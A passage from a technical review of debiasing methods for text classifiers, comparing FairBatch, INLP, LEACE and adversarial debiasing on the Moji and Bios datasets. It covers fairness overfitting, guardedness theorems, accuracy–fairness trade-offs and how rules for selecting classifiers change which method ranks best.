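FairBatch adjusts its sampling according to losses on the training data, and a network can treat groups equally on that data but not on new examples. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this on COMPAS with neural networks. Disparities were larger on test data than on training data for every method plotted, especially with few training examples. For some fairness methods, the difference between test and training disparities was twice as large as with ordinary training.

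As a remedy, they drew half of each batch from each group. The table gives the gap in demographic parity on test data, with gender as the attribute:

| Fairness method | 250 training examples, before → after | 2,500 training examples, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the gap in predictions (DiffDP) | 0.056 → 0.042 | 0.026 → 0.003 |
| Penalty on statistical dependence (HSIC) | 0.101 → 0.059 | 0.098 → 0.008 |
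| Prejudice Remover | 0.128 → 0.106 | 0.136 → 0.126 |

Balancing helped all three methods, but Prejudice Remover only slightly. For the other two, the improvement was greatest with the most data, which would be surprising if balancing worked by reducing overfitting. Balanced batches may instead have made the penalties more accurate, because each batch contained enough examples from both groups to compare them.

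This is fixed balancing by group size, which changes nothing on Moji, and Laakom and colleagues did not test FairBatch.

Their theory is more useful for text. For equalized odds, it limits how far replacing one example can move the measured disparity:

$$\text{change} \le \frac{2}{m + 2}$$

Here $m$ is the number of examples in the smallest cell. The limit is 0.002 when that cell has 1,000 examples and 0.5 when it has two.

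### Cells with two texts

In practice, some cells do contain only two texts. The four-group version of Bios that Han and colleagues used has 72,578 training texts, of which 221 are about rappers. The table below shows roughly how those 221 split across the four groups. Its last column shows how often each text would appear in one pass if all four groups of rappers were sampled equally.

| Group of rappers | Texts | Appearances per text |
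|---|---|---|
| Men, wealthy countries | 165 | 0.3 |
| Men, other countries | 34 | 1.6 |
| Women, wealthy countries | 20 | 2.8 |
| Women, other countries | 2 | 28 |

If the last group still had the highest loss, FairBatch would draw its two biographies even more often, but repeating them adds no information about how other women in this group describe their work. A network with enough capacity can memorise both texts. Their loss is then close to zero, which leaves FairBatch no measured disadvantage to correct. One unusual biography can also dominate an average over two and make FairBatch correct for a gap that does not exist in the wider population.

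The test data has the same shortage of examples. The test set is less than half the size of the training set, so it should contain about one woman rapper from outside the wealthy countries. Her group's true positive rate would then be either 0% or 100%. The shortage also limits fixed balancing, and no sampler can make up for it. Roh and colleagues acknowledge that FairBatch does not directly help where fairness depends on collecting more data.

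## Whether removing group information makes predictions fair

INLP and adversarial debiasing rest on the idea that a classifier becomes fairer when its representation reveals less about a person's group. For INLP, the argument has three steps:

1. The head receives only vectors in which the attribute is linearly guarded.
2. A linear head that cannot read the attribute from its input cannot make predictions that depend on it.
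3. A head whose predictions do not depend on the attribute treats the groups equally.

Ravfogel and colleagues argued for the first two steps in 2020. They used "fairness" to mean that the head is "oblivious" to the attribute. They acknowledged that an oblivious head does not necessarily satisfy equal opportunity or equalized odds, and relied on their experiments to show that obliviousness correlates with these criteria.

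### Guarded vectors on new texts

A projection guards the attribute only on the texts used to compute it, so the group means differ slightly on new texts. For LEACE, He and colleagues show that the squared difference, measured in whitened coordinates, grows roughly in proportion to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of examples used to fit the eraser. This ratio is 0.003 for BERT's vectors and all 257,000 training biographies, but it would be 0.85 for an eraser fitted only to the roughly 900 rappers.

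On photographs of faces, a linear classifier predicted the erased attribute with an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, and between 0.538 and 0.554 on new photographs. The first step of the argument is therefore nearly right for linear classifiers when the training set is large.

### What a linear head can reveal

In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell examine the second step. They measure what a class of predictors $V$ can learn about the attribute from a vector as

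$$I_V(h \to z) = H_V(z) - H_V(z \mid h)$$

$H_V(z)$ is the lowest average log loss of a constant guess, and $H_V(z \mid h)$ is the lowest average log loss that a predictor in $V$ can reach given $h$. The attribute $z$ is guarded up to $\varepsilon$ if $H_V(z) - H_V(z \mid h) < \varepsilon$.

For a head with two classes, they prove that the predictions also reveal less than $\varepsilon$ about the group, provided the classifiers output only two possible probabilities. Someone who sees only a yes or no prediction can do no better than guess one group for "yes" and the other for "no". This rule splits the vectors along the head's boundary, so it is a linear classifier of $h$, and guardedness already limits how well it can predict the group.

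A head with more than two classes has several boundaries. Someone guessing gender from the head's predictions can combine these boundaries into a rule that no single linear classifier could express. This is how heads trained to expose gender could recover it from guarded biographies. In a separate test with 15 random pairs of occupations, ordinary two-class heads revealed much less about gender than heads trained to expose it.

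They also prove a fairness guarantee for two equally large groups. If no linear classifier predicts the group with an accuracy more than $\varepsilon$ above chance, the shares of the two groups that a two-class linear head labels positive differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 2 percentage points, the shares differ by at most 4 points, however unevenly the groups are spread over the classes. This guarantees approximate demographic parity but does not limit the TPR gap.

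### Equal means with unequal true positive rates

A simple example shows how a guarded representation can still produce a large TPR gap. Suppose the representation is a single score with these averages:

| | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | +3 | −3 |
| Group B | +1 | −1 |

The four cells are the same size, and the scores in each are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Both groups have an overall mean of 0, so the attribute is linearly guarded under the loss definition. INLP with logistic regression would stop before removing anything.

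A head that labels scores above 0 as positive correctly classifies 99.9% of group A's positives but only 84.1% of group B's, a gap of 15.7 points. The gap is just as large for negatives. B does worse because the score separates its positives and negatives less clearly. The head still satisfies demographic parity, because it labels exactly half of each group positive.

The same example shows why the two-class theorem needs its assumption about probabilities. A head with a threshold of 2 would label 42% of group A and 8% of group B positive. Someone who guessed the group from these predictions would be right 67% of the time. The score would not count as guarded under the theorem's assumption, or under the accuracy definition in the original INLP paper.

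INLP's within-class refinement does find a difference to remove, because the group means among the positives are 2 apart. But the representation in this example has only one direction, so projecting it out deletes the score and all information about the task. The head then treats the groups equally only because its input is the same for every example. A real representation has other directions that may carry task information, so the damage depends on how much the task and group directions overlap.

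Sampling more of B's positives keeps the score and lowers the threshold:

| Threshold | TPR, group A | TPR, group B | B's negatives misclassified | Accuracy | Fairness score over both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 15.9% | 92.0% | 84.3 |
| −0.33 | 100.0% | 90.8% | 25.1% | 91.3% | 81.4 |
| −1 | 100.0% | 97.7% | 50.0% | 86.4% | 66.2 |

At a threshold of −1, the TPR gap for positives is only about 2 points, so the head nearly satisfies equal opportunity in its original form, which ignores negatives. But it misclassifies half of group B's negatives and 2.3% of group A's, and the fairness score over both classes falls by 18 points.

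For a head that minimises errors, the threshold reaches −1 when the sampler draws B's positives about eight times as often as they occur in the data. FairBatch cannot reach this threshold in its equal-opportunity form, because it keeps the total share of positives fixed. Even if it drew every positive from group B, the threshold would fall only to about −0.33. When FairBatch covers both classes, as on Moji, it samples more of B's positives and negatives, so by symmetry the threshold stays at 0 and the gap at 15.7 points.

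None of these remedies improves the score itself. Resampling could improve it if it also trained the encoder, or hidden layers above it, on more of B's texts, but that is not possible with a frozen representation and a linear head.

### Hiding the attribute completely

Nonlinear erasure would detect the difference in this example, since guessing "A" whenever the score is above 2 or below −2 is right 84% of the time. But even removing all group information doesn't ensure equal true positive rates (see the section on adversarial debiasing). A gap can remain even when the head uses the vectors optimally.

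Suppose the score can only be +1 or −1, and half of each group is positive. In group A, 95% of positives score +1 and 95% of negatives score −1. In group B, both figures are 75%. Half of each group scores +1, so no classifier can use the score to predict the group. But a head that labels +1 as positive still has a true positive rate of 95% in group A and 75% in group B.

Leteno and colleagues express the distinction through mutual information, which is zero only if two variables are independent. Demographic parity requires $I(\hat{y}; z) = 0$, and equalized odds requires $I(\hat{y}; z \mid y) = 0$. Han and colleagues use a label-aware discriminator to try to meet the second condition.

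Complete removal also has a cost when the groups have different shares of positives, as Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove. If a two-class classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates in the two groups obey

$$\mathrm{Err}_A + \mathrm{Err}_B \;\ge\; \big|P(y=1 \mid z=A) - P(y=1 \mid z=B)\big|$$

A group's error rate is at least the difference between the share of the group that the classifier labels positive and the share that is actually positive. Under demographic parity, the classifier labels the same share positive in both groups. By the triangle inequality, the two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least the difference between their actual shares of positives.

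In the loan example, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, so the two groups' error rates add up to at least 20 points. On Moji's training data, where 80% of AAE tweets and 20% of SAE tweets are happy, they add up to at least 60 points, so accuracy on such data can be at most 70%. Equal opportunity does not limit accuracy in this way, because a perfect classifier satisfies it. The theorem also implies no loss of accuracy on a balanced test set, where both dialects have the same share of happy tweets.

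A second theorem identifies when hiding the group does help. It limits the difference between the groups' error rates:

$$|\mathrm{Err}_A - \mathrm{Err}_B| \;\le\; n_A + n_B + d_{\mathrm{TV}} + D$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the lowest possible error rates for each group, $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the distance between the groups' representations, and $D$ measures how much the best decision rules for the two groups differ. Removing group information reduces only $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$. In the example with scores of +1 and −1, $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ and $D$ are both zero, but the lowest possible error rates are 5% and 25%. The theorem therefore allows a difference in error rates of up to 30 percentage points, and the actual difference is 20.

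Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial debiasing on the Adult census data, with gender as the attribute:

| Weight of the discriminator's loss | Error rate | Sum of the groups' error rates | Difference between them | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5 | 11.5 | 18.9 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 11.2 | 2.8 |

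Adversarial training removed most of the gap in demographic parity and hardly changed the difference in error rates. The first theorem does not explain why the errors increased. It only requires the error rates for men and women to add up to at least 19.7 points, the difference between their shares of high earners, and they already added up to 27.5 points without debiasing.

### Leakage within classes

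On skewed data, guarding an attribute across the whole dataset can create a new TPR gap. He and colleagues derive its direction from the equal group means. Let $d$ be the distance between the average scores of positives and negatives, and suppose it is the same in both groups. Let $\beta$ be the share of positives in group A minus the share in group B. If both groups have the same overall mean, then within each class A's average score minus B's is

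$$m_A - m_B = -\beta d$$

For AAE and SAE tweets in Moji's training data, $\beta$ is 0.6. Suppose $d = 3$ and the scores again have a standard deviation of 1. If SAE tweets average 0 when sad and 3 when happy, AAE tweets must average −1.8 and 1.2 for both dialects to have the same mean, 0.6. A classifier with a threshold of 0.6 then recognises 99.2% of happy SAE tweets but only 72.6% of happy AAE tweets. An untreated classifier tends to make the opposite mistake, labelling too many AAE tweets happy.

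He and colleagues observed such a reversal in 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which shows that the patient has received treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Besides LEACE, they tested their own version, TC-LEACE, which removes the group differences within each class:

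| Vectors | Detecting a collapsed lung with a tube (AUC) | Detecting one without a tube (AUC) | Predicting the tube within a diagnosis (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.949 | 0.886 | 0.870 |
| LEACE | 0.614 | 0.808 | 0.771 |
| TC-LEACE | 0.887 | 0.854 | 0.767 |

The first two columns are for linear heads and compare each kind of patient with people who had neither condition. LEACE turned an advantage of 0.063 for patients with tubes into a disadvantage of 0.194, while TC-LEACE left an advantage of only 0.033. Nonlinear heads could still use much of the information that linear heads lost, and a neural network's overall AUC for collapsed lungs fell by only 0.021 after LEACE.

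The last column shows the better result from a linear classifier and a neural network. Most of the leakage that remains is nonlinear, since a linear classifier alone reached 0.606 after LEACE and 0.624 after TC-LEACE. TC-LEACE would bring the linear classifier's score to 0.5 on the data used to fit it, but only about 100 of those images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, which is too few to estimate the direction well.

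When the attribute and the task are unrelated, $\beta$ is zero, and guardedness neither forces nor prevents a shift, as in the example with averages of ±3 and ±1.

### Leakage and fairness across methods

*Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) measured leakage and fairness for the same classifiers on Moji and Bios. Two of the methods it tested handle group information in opposite ways. Gate gives the classifier the person's group as an extra input and trains it on balanced data. The paper's own contrastive method moves texts with the same label closer together and texts from the same group further apart, so that the groups mix.

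| Method | Moji: leakage (%) | Moji: fairness | Bios: leakage (%) | Bios: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 87.9 | 61.2 | 98.0 | 85.1 |
| INLP | 86.7 | 85.6 | 97.6 | 88.6 |
| Adversarial, three discriminators | 78.8 | 90.4 | 88.6 | 90.6 |
| FairBatch | 88.4 | 90.6 | 98.0 | 89.5 |
| Gate | 100.0 | 90.1 | 100.0 | 90.4 |
| Contrastive, groups mixed overall | 54.2 | 88.1 | 76.3 | 84.3 |
| Contrastive, groups mixed within classes | 80.1 | 84.1 | 84.9 | 85.2 |

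Low leakage is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high fairness score. Gate was among the fairest methods on both datasets, although its representation reveals the group completely. The contrastive method with the lowest leakage on Bios was no fairer than the untreated classifier.

Shen and colleagues also report correlations between low leakage and fairness of 0.072 on Moji and −0.222 on Bios. These correlations are weaker evidence than the individual cases. The team fitted a normal distribution to five runs of each method and drew 20,000 points from each of five families of methods to compute them. All these points come from 40 runs of eight classifiers per dataset, and a different selection of methods could change the correlation. A correlation across methods also doesn't show what happens when a single method removes more or less information.

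INLP raised the fairness score on Moji by 24 points but reduced leakage by about one point. The attacker used to measure leakage was a neural network, while INLP's head is linear. INLP may have removed most of the group information that this head could use and left information that only a nonlinear classifier can find. Leakage to a neural network is therefore a poor guide to what a linear head does.

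Erasure narrows gaps in some settings. Shao and colleagues used linear erasure with the true attribute labels to reduce the TPR gap associated with display names on Stack Overflow answers from 4.9 to 2.0 points. In other settings, the same method barely changed gaps of about 10 and 12 points. Askari and Golnari (2026) report in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* that erasing sex, race and age with LEACE reduced age-related gaps in how often a chest X-ray classifier labeled sick patients healthy.

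### When removal is itself the aim

Erasure is easier to justify when the goal is to hide the attribute. He et al. consider a hospital that shares X-ray vectors so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but does not want to reveal who has had a chest tube. FairBatch would not help here, because it doesn't reduce leakage.

Erasure is also useful when later uses are unknown. FairBatch and TC-LEACE both need task labels, and FairBatch corrects for only one task at a time. LEACE and INLP without its within-class refinement need only attribute labels, and anyone can train a new head on the resulting vectors. If the groups are the same size and no linear classifier can predict the group better than chance, the $2\varepsilon$ bound gives near demographic parity for every later two-class linear head.

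Linear erasure gives limited privacy, however, because neural networks can still recover much of the attribute. Some disclosure is also unavoidable if the vectors are to stay useful. In the X-ray data, the diagnosis alone predicts whether a patient has a chest tube with an AUC of 0.886, so anyone who can read the diagnosis perfectly from the vectors can predict the tube at least that well.

Removing demographic information also doesn't hide whether a person's record was in the training data. Askari and Golnari trained 200 heads on random halves of the patients and measured how well an attacker could tell which patients each head was trained on. Removing the information with LEACE left the attacker's success unchanged. The size of the head mattered more. On vectors from RAD-DINO, an encoder for X-rays, the attacker's AUC was 0.907 for a network with a hidden layer and 0.694 for a linear head,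 though the two were about equally good at diagnosis.

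## The three methods side by side on tweets and biographies

Each of the three methods has a setting that controls the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The setting is the number of rounds for INLP, the step size $\alpha$ for FairBatch, and the weight $\lambda$ of the discriminator's loss for adversarial debiasing. Each method can therefore produce many classifiers, and its rank in a comparison depends partly on which one the researchers pick.

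### Trade-off curves, accuracy budgets and DTO

Researchers usually train a method at many settings and plot each classifier's accuracy against its fairness score. They drop every classifier that another one beats on both scores, and the rest form the method's trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier. A method whose entire curve lies above another's is fairer at every level of accuracy. The curves for these methods often cross, so there is rarely a single best method.

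A table needs a single classifier for each method. One way to choose it is to set an accuracy budget. With a budget of 5%, researchers take the fairest classifier whose accuracy on the validation data is at most 5 points below that of the untreated classifier, and then report its scores on the test data. Another way is to pick the classifier with the lowest distance to optimum (DTO), which the software library fairlib defines as the straight-line distance from a classifier's two scores to a perfect result on both. In percent, this is

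$$\mathrm{DTO} = \sqrt{(100 - \text{accuracy})^2 + (100 - \text{fairness})^2}$$

The untreated classifier on Moji has an accuracy of 72.30 and a fairness score of 61.19, which are 27.70 and 38.81 points short of 100. The squares of these gaps are 767.3 and 1,506.2, which add up to 2,273.5, and the square root of that sum is 47.68.

The formula gives the two scores equal weight. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) point out in *Fair Enough* that this assumes users care equally about accuracy and fairness. But because the shortfalls are squared, an extra point lowers DTO more on whichever score is further from 100. For the untreated classifier, one more point of fairness lowers DTO by about 0.81 and one more point of accuracy by 0.58. For a classifier with an accuracy of 74 and a fairness score of 90, one more point of fairness lowers DTO by 0.36 and one more point of accuracy by 0.93, which is 2.6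 times as much.

Han and colleagues, who first used DTO on these data in 2021, reported it on a different scale. They divided each score by the best one in their table before computing the distance, so a classifier's DTO depended on the other methods in the table.

### Results within an accuracy budget

Han and colleagues ran all three methods on both datasets in 2022. They froze the encoders and trained only the layers above them. The figures are averages over five runs, except for INLP, which they ran once. On Moji, with a budget of 5%, the results were:

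| Method | Accuracy (%) | Fairness | DTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 72.30 ± 0.46 | 61.19 ± 1.44 | 47.68 |
| INLP | 70.92 | 85.36 | 32.56 |
| FairBatch | 74.18 ± 0.62 | 90.47 ± 1.40 | 27.52 |
| Adversarial, one discriminator | 68.06 ± 10.13 | 92.92 ± 4.08 | 32.71 |
| Adversarial, several discriminators (DAdv) | 71.86 ± 0.48 | 94.72 ± 1.35 | 28.63 |
| Label-aware, one discriminator | 70.30 ± 0.47 | 95.19 ± 1.17 | 30.09 |
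| Label-aware DAdv | 72.36 ± 1.00 | 95.91 ± 1.56 | 27.94 |

FairBatch beat INLP on both scores and had the lowest DTO. Label-aware DAdv was 5.4 points fairer than FairBatch and 1.8 points less accurate, which many users would consider a good trade-off. DTO ranks label-aware DAdv slightly behind FairBatch because it measures distance from 100% accuracy, which no method comes near on Moji. The most accurate classifiers in any of these comparisons reach about 76%. If DTO used 76% instead, the distance would be 9.7 for FairBatch and 5.5 for label-aware DAdv.

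FairBatch also stopped at a fairness score of about 90. Raising the budget to 10% led to the same classifier, so allowing a larger loss of accuracy did not improve fairness. INLP's fairness score rose to 91.3 with the larger budget, but its accuracy fell to 61.9%. The label-aware method with one discriminator reached a fairness score of 96.7 at an accuracy of 67.4%.

The average for standard adversarial debiasing probably includes a failed run. Four runs at 72.6% accuracy and one at 50% would give almost exactly the reported standard deviation of 10.1 points. A classifier with 50% accuracy on this balanced test set has most likely given every tweet the same label. Its TPR is then 100% for one class and 0% for the other in both dialects, so it has no TPR gap and a fairness score of 100. One score of 100 and four of about 91 would also account for the reported fairness of 92.9 ± 4.1. If so,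 the four successful runs had a DTO of about 29 and were roughly as fair as FairBatch.

With the 10% budget, standard adversarial debiasing had an accuracy of 62.5 ± 11.6%, which is consistent with two failed runs out of five. A larger budget allows the selection of settings where training sometimes collapses, and each collapse raises the average fairness score.

For the biographies, Han and colleagues used the version with four groups:

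| Method | Accuracy, fairness (5% budget) | DTO | Accuracy, fairness (10% budget) | DTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 81.52, 55.54 | 48.15 | unchanged | unchanged |
| INLP | 80.41, 59.39 | 45.09 | unchanged | unchanged |
| FairBatch | 80.57, 61.80 | 42.86 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Adversarial, one discriminator | 77.22, 61.99 | 44.31 | 74.59, 62.87 | 44.99 |
| DAdv | 78.10, 62.60 | 43.34 | 73.44, 68.76 | 41.01 |
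| Label-aware, one discriminator | 77.64, 63.71 | 42.63 | 73.76, 66.41 | 42.62 |
| Label-aware DAdv | 77.47, 63.73 | 42.70 | 73.07, 71.64 | 39.11 |

With the smaller budget, the methods were hard to tell apart. The fairness scores of FairBatch and the adversarial variants differed by less than 2 points, and their standard deviations were between 1.9 and 3.5. The FairBatch classifier lost less accuracy than any other debiased classifier. Only the adversarial methods became fairer with the larger budget, and label-aware DAdv gained the most.

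Han and colleagues attribute INLP's weak results to its use after training, when the rest of the model can no longer adapt. They think FairBatch's performance is limited by its reliance on resampling. Both explanations are plausible, but the paper doesn't test either experimentally.

The label-aware discriminator has more parameters than the standard one, so an even larger standard discriminator was trained to test whether size explains the benefit. On Moji this raised accuracy to 72.5%, but fairness stayed at 92.0, below the 95.2 of the label-aware version. Size alone therefore does not explain the gain in fairness, although the larger standard discriminator had the better DTO on Moji (28.66 against 30.09). Reweighting the discriminator's training examples so that each group counted equally within a class did not improve DTO on either dataset under either budget.

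### Results after more tuning

The fairlib benchmark came out in the same year and has only two groups for the biographies, men and women. It shows much smaller differences between the methods:

| Method | Moji: accuracy, fairness | DTO | Bios: accuracy, fairness | DTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 72.30, 61.19 | 47.68 | 82.25, 85.11 | 23.17 |
| INLP | 73.34, 85.60 | 30.30 | 82.30, 88.62 | 21.04 |
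| FairBatch | 75.06, 90.55 | 26.67 | 82.24, 89.50 | 20.63 |
| Adversarial, one discriminator | 75.64, 89.33 | 26.59 | 81.66, 90.74 | 20.54 |
| DAdv | 75.55, 90.40 | 26.27 | 81.85, 90.64 | 20.42 |
| Label-aware DAdv | 75.02, 90.87 | 26.60 | 81.91, 88.96 | 21.19 |
| Loss-gap objective | 75.28, 89.23 | 26.97 | 81.78, 88.87 | 21.35 |
| Fixed balancing | 75.39, 87.75 | 27.49 | 83.83, 90.54 | 18.73 |

On Moji, every method except INLP has a DTO between 26.3 and 27.5, and INLP's is about 3 points worse than that range. The gap is smaller on Bios, where INLP's DTO is 0.5 above that of standard adversarial debiasing, with FairBatch's in between. FairBatch's fairness score on Bios has a standard deviation of 1.25 points over five runs, enough to move its DTO by about 0.6, so these results do not establish an order among the three.

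Fixed balancing has a clear lead on Bios and is the only method there that is noticeably more accurate than the untreated classifier. This gain is surprising if the method drops texts, because balancing the genders within each occupation would then remove most of the training data. In Han and colleagues' 2021 experiments, the same form of balancing reduced accuracy from 82.3% to 79.4%.

The fairlib team credits better tuning and model selection for the improvements over earlier papers. INLP benefited most, with its DTO falling by 15.9 points on Moji and 9.2 on Bios, compared with 7.4 and 2.2 for standard adversarial debiasing and 2.0 and 0.5 for FairBatch. The earlier INLP figures match those in the 2021 paper, where INLP left a wider TPR gap on Moji (33.8 points) than no debiasing (31.0).

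On Bios, INLP's DTO fell because its accuracy rose from 70.5% to 82.3%, which outweighed a drop in its fairness score from 93.3 to 88.6. The new classifier removes less bias than the old one, probably because it uses fewer rounds of projection.

The trade-off curves in fairlib add some detail that results from single classifiers lack. On Moji, most methods perform similarly up to a fairness score of about 90, and label-aware DAdv does best beyond that. On Bios, the fairlib paper suggests that the loss-gap objective may be the best choice because it reaches much higher fairness at similar accuracy, even though its DTO in the table is worse than INLP's. This objective's weights have no limits, unlike FairBatch's, so its longer curve is some evidence that those limits restrict FairBatch's performance.

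### Why the rankings differ

A further comparison, *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness (2022)*, ran all three methods on Moji's standard data again. Together with the earlier papers, it shows how much each method's DTO varies between studies. The first row applies the current formula to the scores of 2021:

| Study | INLP | Adversarial, one discriminator | FairBatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, 2021 | 46.2 | 34.0 | not run |
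| Han and colleagues, 2022, 5% budget | 32.6 | 32.7 | 27.5 |
| fairlib, 2022 | 30.3 | 26.6 | 26.7 |
| *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* | 32.3 | 26.7 | 26.8 |

FairBatch's results hardly change across the studies, and INLP does clearly worse in each one. Adversarial debiasing matches FairBatch in the two studies with the most careful tuning. The studies' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be, because they come from the same research group at the University of Melbourne and share much of their code and experimental design.

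The fairlib team says that INLP's results for a fixed number of rounds depend heavily on the random seed, and therefore reports only one run. The team considered choosing the number of rounds separately for each seed, but thought this unfair to methods that keep one setting for all seeds. Han and colleagues did choose it separately for each run in 2021, and the TPR gap on Moji still had a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The gap from a single INLP run can therefore easily be a few points above or below the average.

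The results on Bios differ mainly because the groups differ. With four groups instead of two, the TPR gap adds up four distances from the overall rate rather than two. If two groups are 5 points above that rate and two are 5 points below, the distances add up to 20 points. With only one group 5 points above and one 5 points below, they add up to 10. The largest difference between any two groups is 10 points in both cases.

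This also changes how DTO weights accuracy and fairness. The untreated classifier with four groups falls short by 18.5 points in accuracy and 44.5 in fairness, so a point of fairness counts 2.4 times as much as a point of accuracy. With two groups, the shortfalls are 17.8 and 14.9, so accuracy counts slightly more. A method that gives up accuracy for fairness, as label-aware DAdv did with the 10% budget, looks better with four groups than with two.

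The choice of BERT vector also matters. Some studies use the vector of a special token at the start of the text, and others average the vectors of all its tokens. Han and colleagues found that averaging alone raised accuracy on the biographies by 1.4 points and narrowed the TPR gap by 2.4 points. That is larger than most of the differences between the debiasing methods in the fairlib table.

### With a fine-tuned encoder

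The encoder was frozen in all of these experiments, which restricts adversarial debiasing in particular because it cannot change how the encoder represents a text. It could train only the layers above BERT, which had about 1 million parameters, compared with 110 million in BERT. Chi, Chang and colleagues (2022) trained BERT itself in *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification*.

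Their own method trains the encoder to place texts with the same label close together. A second term in the loss pushes apart texts that share both a label and a group. Together, the two terms encourage texts with the same label to mix across groups. In the version that worked best, they froze the encoder and trained a classifier on top of it. They compared this with INLP, standard adversarial debiasing and DAdv, but not with FairBatch. All the baselines took the class label into account, and INLP fitted each linear classifier on texts from a single class.

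On the biographies, INLP matched the contrastive method's trade-off between F1 (which combines precision and recall) and the gap in equalized odds, but its results varied more between runs. Both adversarial methods were less stable and did worse than INLP, whereas on Moji they usually did better.

The second dataset had about 43,000 online comments for the classifier to label as toxic or not, and the attribute was whether a comment mentioned Black identity. INLP had a smaller gap than the contrastive method when F1 was between 0.62 and 0.64, but a larger one when F1 was around 0.58.

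Chi and colleagues tried four values of $\lambda$ for adversarial debiasing on each dataset, between 0.1 and 2, whereas *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, which reports the Melbourne experiments, tried 60 between 0.001 and 1,000. A wider search might have found a better setting. Their experiments do show that INLP can be a strong baseline on an encoder already fine-tuned for the task.

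INLP's results depended heavily on which version of BERT Chi and colleagues used. INLP worked well when they took BERT from the epoch with the lowest validation loss, but had almost no effect on bias when they took it from the last epoch, although both encoders had the same training objective. With the original BERT, which Ravfogel and colleagues had used for their biographies, task performance fell sharply as the number of INLP rounds grew. A weak INLP result in another paper may therefore be due as much to the encoder as to INLP.

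### When the data are more or less skewed

Moji's standard training set has only one degree of skew. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* varied the strength of the link between dialect and sentiment and the share of happy tweets, while keeping the test set balanced, to see whether the methods would still rank in the same order.

When happy and sad tweets were equally common, most debiasing methods kept roughly the same accuracy and fairness as the share of happy tweets written in AAE rose from 20% to 80%. But INLP's scores varied with this share, as the untreated classifier's did.

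When the classes were unequal, with 90% happy tweets in the training data, the fairness of FairBatch and adversarial debiasing also began to depend on the link between dialect and sentiment. The best results came from fixed reweighting and the variant of the loss-gap objective that compares each cell with the overall loss. Both correct for class size as well as group size, whereas FairBatch keeps the share of each class in its batches unchanged.

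The experiment on the biographies used versions of the data ranging from the original, through one with all cells equal in size, to ones in which the original imbalance was reversed. FairBatch has no results for the two most extreme versions because the program stopped with an error when a batch contained no texts from one of the cells. The method can be adapted to skip such cells, but it would still have few texts from which to estimate their loss.

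When the experiment changed only the gender balance within occupations, adversarial debiasing and DAdv were the fairest methods. The study suggests this is because their discriminators ignore the class, so having 28 occupations does not make their task harder. On Moji, the study treats the same feature as a weakness, because a discriminator that ignores the class does not aim for equal opportunity. Among the debiasing methods, INLP's fairness again depended most on the skew.

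INLP did come first on a small third dataset. The methods predicted how positive 2,883 Facebook posts were on a scale from 1 to 9, and fairness meant that predictions correlated equally well with the true ratings for male and female authors. INLP reached a DTO of 31.7, compared with 33.7 for adversarial debiasing, 35.0 for FairBatch and 39.5 without treatment. The study attributes this to the small amount of data, which suits a linear method but causes the others to overfit. But when the methods predicted how excited the same posts were, INLP had the largest difference in correlation between men and women, so its advantage may not carry over even to another rating of the same texts.

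### One set of classifiers, seven rankings

Even with the same data and the same trained classifiers, the winner can change with the rule for selecting them. In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues applied seven selection rules from earlier work to INLP and three adversarial methods, using the biographies with four groups. They chose the classifiers on validation data and computed each one's DTO on the test data:

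| Rule for choosing the classifier | INLP | Adversarial | DAdv | Label-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest DTO | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
| Most accurate | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Most accurate with 5 points more fairness | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | **39.5** |
| Most accurate with 10 points more fairness | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | **39.0** |
| Fairest | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Fairest within 5 points of accuracy | 41.9 | 41.2 | **40.4** | 43.8 |
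| Fairest within 10 points of accuracy | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |

Each of the three methods wins under at least one rule, so a paper can make any of them look best by its choice of rule. INLP wins only under rules that leave out fairness.

The rows also show a gap in INLP's trade-off curve. Its classifier with the lowest DTO had an accuracy of 81.4% and a fairness score of 62.4. The next one that was at least 5 points fairer on the validation data had an accuracy of only 53.8%. This may be why INLP's results on Bios in the 2022 paper were identical under the 5% and 10% budgets, as neither allowed a fairer classifier.

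INLP's fairest classifier had a perfect fairness score of 100 but an accuracy of only 29.8%. Professors make up 30% of these biographies, so the classifier probably labelled everyone a professor. Selecting for fairness alone will pick a classifier like this whenever one of the settings tried produces it.

To avoid selection, Han and colleagues propose measuring the area under the whole trade-off curve, where a larger area is better. By this measure DAdv comes first with 44.5, followed by the label-aware method (44.0), standard adversarial debiasing (43.6) and INLP (39.8). The top three are too close to rank without an estimate of how much the area varies between runs. Users who need a minimum accuracy can measure only the area under the part of the curve above it. Han and colleagues also ask researchers to publish a table of true and predicted labels for each group, so that anyone can compute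 a different fairness score. For Bios with four groups, this requires about 3,000 numbers.

*Fair Enough* did not include FairBatch. The three studies above that ran all three methods on these data date from 2022.

### What each method needs

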